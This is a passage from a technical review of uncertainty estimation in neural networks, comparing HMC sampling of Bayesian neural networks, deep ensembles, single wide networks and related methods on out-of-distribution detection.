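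Low R-hat values for individual weights are also weak evidence that the chains moved between different solutions. As a forum participant points out, weights that don't affect the fit to the data follow the prior, so they look the same in any chain. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* shows that this problem grows with the size of the network. Its simplest model multiplies the input by a sum of M products, each of two weights. If the sum has to equal β, the covariance between the two weights in a product is only β/M, so with many products each weight looks almost like a draw from the prior. In a large network, R-hat can therefore be near 1 for most weights even if each chain stayed near a single solution.

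In the forum discussion, Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the 2021 study, compared the posterior of a large network to a shell of finely veined marble, with the good solutions forming the veins. He took the weight-space R-hat values as a sign that HMC was not finding paths between some regions. He reasoned that if relabelled hidden units were the only obstacle, the R-hat values of the predictions would have been fine everywhere, but some were not. He was not sure that anyone, including his own team, had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network, but he found HMC much less hopeless than he would have expected.

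R-hat also can't detect an error that all the chains share. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior probability and another 10%, but every chain spends half its time in each. The chains agree, so R-hat is 1, but their average gives the second region five times too much weight. HMC's acceptance test rules out such an error in the long run, but 240 samples per chain may be too few.

The comparison with ensembles on CIFAR-100 and SVHN depends on how well the chains covered the posterior, and a better sampler might change the scores in either direction. The dark-pixel result hardly depends on that coverage, because the lemma is exact and the weights it describes follow a plain Gaussian that HMC samples easily.

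Imperfect sampling may also matter less for predictions than for weights. *Challenges in Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) found that chains that had not converged in weight space could still predict very accurately. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), longer runs and other adjustments generally improved the weight diagnostics but barely changed the predictions. Both results are for familiar kinds of data, so they do not show that unconverged chains give the right uncertainty on unseen classes.

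### Reference sampling in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses many chains instead of one long one. The microcanonical ensembles of Sommer and colleagues start many short chains from separately trained networks, partly because NUTS, a version of HMC that sets its own path length, cannot explore enough of the posterior's many modes. The 2026 mini-batch version still uses separate starting points to reach several modes.

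This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that one long chain does about as well as several shorter ones. The size of the network relative to its task may explain part of the difference. Hoffman expects small networks to be harder to sample than large ones, because large ones have many more settings that fit the data and a sampler can move between them more easily. The sampling experiments in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* are consistent with this. With 10 million samples, the posterior of two weights looked fragmented in a network with too few units for its task and much smoother in one with more than enough. The computing budgets also differ. An entire microcanonical chain uses about 120,000 gradient evaluations (60,000 steps with two each), fewer than the 2021 study used for two samples (70,248 each).

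Convergence can be checked more carefully in small regression networks. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) ran four chains per sampler on Boston house prices, each started from a different trained network. NUTS converged on both network sizes. On the larger one, another sampler had R-hat values of at most 1.04, but 10 million gradient evaluations per chain gave the equivalent of only 70 to 170 independent samples, and the paper does not claim full convergence for it. The checks compared the estimated noise level and the test error, so two chains could agree on both and still predict differently far from the data.

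*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses a stronger test, which can also reveal errors that all chains share. The test draws a true function from the prior, generates data from that function and samples the posterior given those data. If the sampling is correct, the true value at any input is equally likely to hold any rank among the sampled values. The paper's benchmark has 3,120 such problems, a third of them with Bayesian neural networks. It keeps a neural network problem only if the predictions of four chains have an R-hat of at most 1.05 at every evaluation point, and 98% of the R-hat values in the problems it keeps are below 1.01.

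This selection makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it may exclude the problems whose modes are most separated, and those problems matter most for the multi-mode explanation. The same procedure would work for a small digit classifier evaluated on letters. The true function is drawn from the prior, so it assigns probabilities to letters too, and the test would show whether the sampled uncertainty about them is correct under that prior. It would not show whether the prior itself is sensible for letters.

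## Can one larger network give the same uncertainty?

Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as a deep ensemble gave equally good uncertainty estimates on shifted inputs. Their study is the strongest challenge to the usual explanation because they accept that ensembles work and dispute only that disagreement between members is the reason.

### Disagreement at a fixed level of member uncertainty

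Abe and colleagues trained ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five separate runs of each design. In their main analysis they measured uncertainty with a quadratic score instead of entropy:

U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

U is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely. As with entropy, the U of the model average equals the mean U of the members plus a disagreement term. For U, this term is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Using entropy instead of U led to the same conclusions.

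Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as in earlier studies. The difference almost vanished when the researchers compared images with the same mean member uncertainty.

A small example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose clear images have a mean member uncertainty of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.02, while blurry images have 0.5 and 0.15, whichever test set they come from. If 10% of the familiar images and 50% of the shifted images are blurry, the mean disagreement is 0.033 on the familiar set and 0.085 on the shifted set. In this example, disagreement only separates blurry images from clear ones, which the members' own uncertainty already does.

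To check this statistically, Abe and colleagues fitted a curve of expected disagreement against member uncertainty for each test set and computed the percentage difference between the areas under the two curves. They shuffled the images between the sets 100 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. In the main examples the difference was about 1%, and in many cases it was not significant. A few differences were large, including one for a DenseNet-169 on photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise, but they followed no consistent pattern across networks or datasets.

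Abe and colleagues contrast this result with exact Bayesian inference. They fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points and found much higher posterior variance outside the range of the data than inside it, even at equal noise levels. They conclude that we should not interpret ensemble members as true posterior samples. But this Gaussian process used an RBF kernel, and Henning and colleagues found that the uncertainty from a ReLU network's kernel follows the data less closely. Exact sampling of a ReLU network might therefore fail the same test.

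### Ensembling and widening help on the same images

For any image, the members' disagreement equals their mean Brier score minus the Brier score of their average prediction. This difference is the gain from ensembling, which Abe and colleagues compared with the gain from making one network wider.

Researchers matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with the same classes. For each image, the researchers computed how much each model improved on a single ResNet-18. The two models' improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1. For an ensemble of a different design, VGG-11, the correlation with the wide network's improvements was 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but uses pictures from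 ImageNet.

Part of this correlation is automatic, because both gains subtract the same baseline network's score. If the three scores for an image were independent and equally variable, the correlation would be 0.5. The control comparisons are therefore more informative than the correlation of 0.81. Abe and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a second single network, or the wide network with a second ensemble, and found no significant change in the pattern of gains. By this measure, an ensemble is about as similar to a wide network as to another ensemble.

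Accuracy under distribution shift followed the same pattern. Across 54 single networks and 380 ensembles, the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CINIC-10 accuracy was nearly the same for both groups. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model, because training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

### Tests on unseen classes

The test sets of Abe and colleagues, including those in the appendices, contain shifted inputs but no unseen classes. Digit classifiers are often individually confident about the notMNIST letters, and this could change the result. Suppose five networks each assign probability 0.95 to one digit on every image, so that the mean member uncertainty is always about 0.10. If they predict the same digit for a 3 but five different digits for a letter, their disagreement is 0 on the 3 and 0.71 on the letter. Comparing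 images with equal member uncertainty would then make the difference in disagreement between digits and letters clearer instead of removing it.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) ran the closest test on unseen classes in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of other images, including plants and animals from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and random noise. Besides entropy, they used the energy score, −ln Σ_k exp(a_k), where a_k are the logits. The table gives the AUROC.

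| Score | Mean of nine sets | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 0.896 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 | 0.911 |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| Disagreement | 0.835 | 0.820 |
| Energy of one network | 0.886 | 0.908 |
| Mean energy of the members | 0.902 | 0.924 |

Disagreement alone did worse than the entropy of a single network. Xia and Bouganis explain that when every member is unsure about an image, their probabilities are all spread out and so cannot differ much. When member uncertainty was equal, members disagreed about as much on familiar classes as on unseen ones for most sets, which extends the 2022 result beyond shifted inputs.

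The ensemble beat a single network even when its score left out disagreement. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the networks make different mistakes when detecting out-of-distribution images, and that averaging their scores cancels some of these mistakes. On this account, training separate networks helps because they differ in which images they score as unfamiliar, not because they predict different classes.

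The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement between members was the best score. Its makers selected photographs because a ResNet classified them confidently, and Xia and Bouganis think that members can disagree more when each is confident. MNIST networks are often confident about letters, so notMNIST may resemble ImageNet-O more than it resembles the other eight sets.

Xia and Bouganis did not compare the ensemble with a larger single network, and part of the ensemble's advantage may come from better classification (16.3% error, against 19.0% for one network). For notMNIST, a fair comparison would be a single network with about 600 units in each of its three hidden layers, which has as many weights as five of the 200-unit networks in the original test. If it matched the ensemble's accuracy on digits and entropy on letters, several modes would be unnecessary.

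### Two sources of variance in wide networks

Random initial weights affect a trained network in two ways, which Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate. In a very wide network, training moves the weights so little that the output stays nearly linear in them. After training on inputs X with labels Y under a squared-error loss, the prediction is

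f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x) (Y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the function the network computes before training. Q(x) determines how much correcting each training error changes the prediction at x, and it depends on the network's gradients at the initial weights. Two ensemble members can therefore differ in f₀, in Q, or in both.

The variance that comes from Q shrinks in proportion to 1/h, where h is the width of the layers. The variance from f₀ remains even at infinite width. With one training input x₁, it is

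Var f(x) = K(x, x) + q² K(x₁, x₁) − 2q K(x, x₁)

where K is the covariance of the outputs of untrained networks and q is the value of Q at x. At x₁ itself, q is 1 and the variance is zero. At an input that the correction does not reach, q is 0 and the members disagree as much as they did before training. As in Young's linear model, this disagreement is left over from the starting weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues isolated each source of variation in ensembles of five fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer, trained on MNIST. They subtracted each network's initial function from its output to keep only the variation in gradients. They started every member from the same weights and added the output of a different untrained network to each to keep only the variation in the initial function. The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of unseen classes, with prediction variance as the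 score.

| Source of variance | Accuracy on digits | Clothing | Handwritten letters | Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (standard ensemble) | 95.7% | 0.974 | 0.930 | 0.991 |
| Gradients only | 94.4% | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.962 |
| Initial function only | 97.5% | 0.988 | 0.943 | 0.995 |

The best detector of letters was the ensemble whose members all started from the same weights. In the linear approximation, the weight settings that fit the data form one connected flat valley, so the useful disagreement did not require separate valleys. But the better detector was also the better classifier, so the initial function may not explain all of the improvement.

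The ranking changed for a much larger network on CIFAR-10, a case the theory does not cover. With a squared-error loss, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.880 with gradient variation only, 0.863 for the standard ensemble and 0.841 with initial-function variation only. With the usual classification loss, the three AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes an "epistemic uncertainty collapse", in which disagreement falls as models get larger. The simplest case is an ensemble whose members are ensembles. Kirsch took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and split them into 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, disagreement between their averaged predictions on house numbers shrank, and so did the AUROC from using that disagreement as an out-of-distribution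 score.

Disagreement falls because each group averages its networks' predictions. If v is the disagreement among an unlimited number of networks, and their predictions differ only slightly, 24 separate networks show a disagreement of about 23v/24. Two groups of 12 show only about v/24 between them, 23 times less. The other 22v/24 is disagreement within the groups, which comparing group averages misses. The average over all 24 networks is the same however they are grouped, so the predictive entropy on house numbers does not change. Grouping therefore lowers the disagreement score but not the entropy measured in the notMNIST test.

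Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble of narrower ones, averaging many internal parts before it gives an answer. This would help explain why one wide network can match an ensemble. To test for the effect, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, at several widths. The networks in wider ensembles disagreed less on both digits and clothing images, and the gap between the mean scores of the two sets also narrowed. Detection still improved slightly, as measured by AUROC. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath, who first observed the decline in disagreement in simple networks, found much worse detection with similar ensembles on CIFAR-10.

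Kirsch also searched for ten different subnetworks inside one wide MNIST network by training masks that switch parts of it off. The subnetworks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. But their predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothing images than the softmax entropy of the original network. Kirsch considers the results consistent with a hidden ensemble but not proof of one.

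Kirsch also states that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their initial weights, so their disagreement vanishes. The formula of Kobayashi and colleagues shows that this holds only if the initial function f₀ is zero or subtracted. Otherwise, differences in f₀ make the ensemble members disagree at any width.

### Language models and shared starting points

Large language models are too expensive for most researchers to train several times, so evidence about ensembles of them is recent. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) combined existing models of similar size into ensembles and trained a family of small character-level models. They measured disagreement by how much pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss on new text.

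Disagreement fell slowly with size, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ is between 0.12 and 0.20 for the public models. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 24% to 37%. The loss above the estimated unavoidable minimum fell faster, by 36% to 51% for the same increase. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that disagreement accounts for a larger share of the remaining error in larger models, though the size of this trend depends on their estimate of the minimum. Disagreement does not reveal errors that all members share, such as those that occur when every member is too small to learn a pattern.

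Ravanbakhsh and colleagues present their results as contrary to those of Abe and colleagues. Their scaling laws predict that beyond some size, an ensemble will have a lower loss than one larger model with the same total number of weights or the same training compute. At the sizes they measured, most ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with scale. On specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, disagreement could be several times higher, and some ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model. Those ensembles were better at predicting unfamiliar kinds of text, but this did not test whether they were better at detecting it.

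Members that share part of their training disagree less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models together up to some point, then continued them separately with the data in different orders. The share of disagreement lost was about

0.857 (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members share. Sharing the first tenth of training loses about 31% of the disagreement between fully separate models, and sharing the first half loses 63%.

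LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes a pretrained model and trains small additions to its weights, preserves even less disagreement between members. When members shared 62.5% of training, full separate continuations kept about 30% of the disagreement by this formula, and LoRA reduced it by a further factor of two to four. Adding a loss term that rewards disagreement did not solve the problem, because the members became individually worse and most of the gain disappeared. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar limit for output heads on a shared model, where five heads with different settings worked better than fifteen identical ones.

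These losses matter for any method that samples around one solution, since the samples share nearly all of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give SWAG-type methods as an example. They also cite a 2026 study that found good diversity in LoRA ensembles for classification, but that study compared the ensembles with other fine-tuned models, not with separately pretrained ones.

### A 2026 benchmark of ensembles and single-mode methods

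In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 uncertainty methods with the same code. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, they trained ten ResNet-18s, each from its own random weights. For the ImageNet ensemble, all ten members started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and differed only through the randomness of fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROC using each method's own measure of epistemic uncertainty as the score, which for the ensemble is disagreement between members. Both "near" and "far" images come from unseen classes, but near images resemble the training classes more.

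| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| One network, temperature adjusted | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Ten heads on one shared network | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
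| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper on the same ensemble | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble beat every single-mode method in the table, but its lead over one network on far out-of-distribution images (0.016) was about as large as the variation between runs of the single network. On ImageNet, where the ensemble's members started from the same pretrained network, the Laplace approximation around one network did as well as the ensemble. Shared training reduces disagreement between members, which could explain this result, although the two tests also differ in dataset and architecture.

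Ten output heads on one shared network detected unseen classes no better than chance on CIFAR-10. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* also proposes several heads on one network, as a substitute for an ensemble that needs less compute, but its network is designed to preserve distances between inputs and might do better.

The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble and changes only the score. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, then measures the difference between the highest and lowest entropies possible within those limits. On near CIFAR-10 images, this raised the AUROC by 0.017, more than half of the ensemble's 0.029 gain over one network. Comparisons between ensembles and single networks therefore depend partly on how researchers turn the members' predictions into a score.

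Hofman and colleagues did not include a larger single network. Training an ensemble on CIFAR-10 took about five hours, compared with half an hour for one network, so the missing comparison is with a single network that also takes five hours to train.
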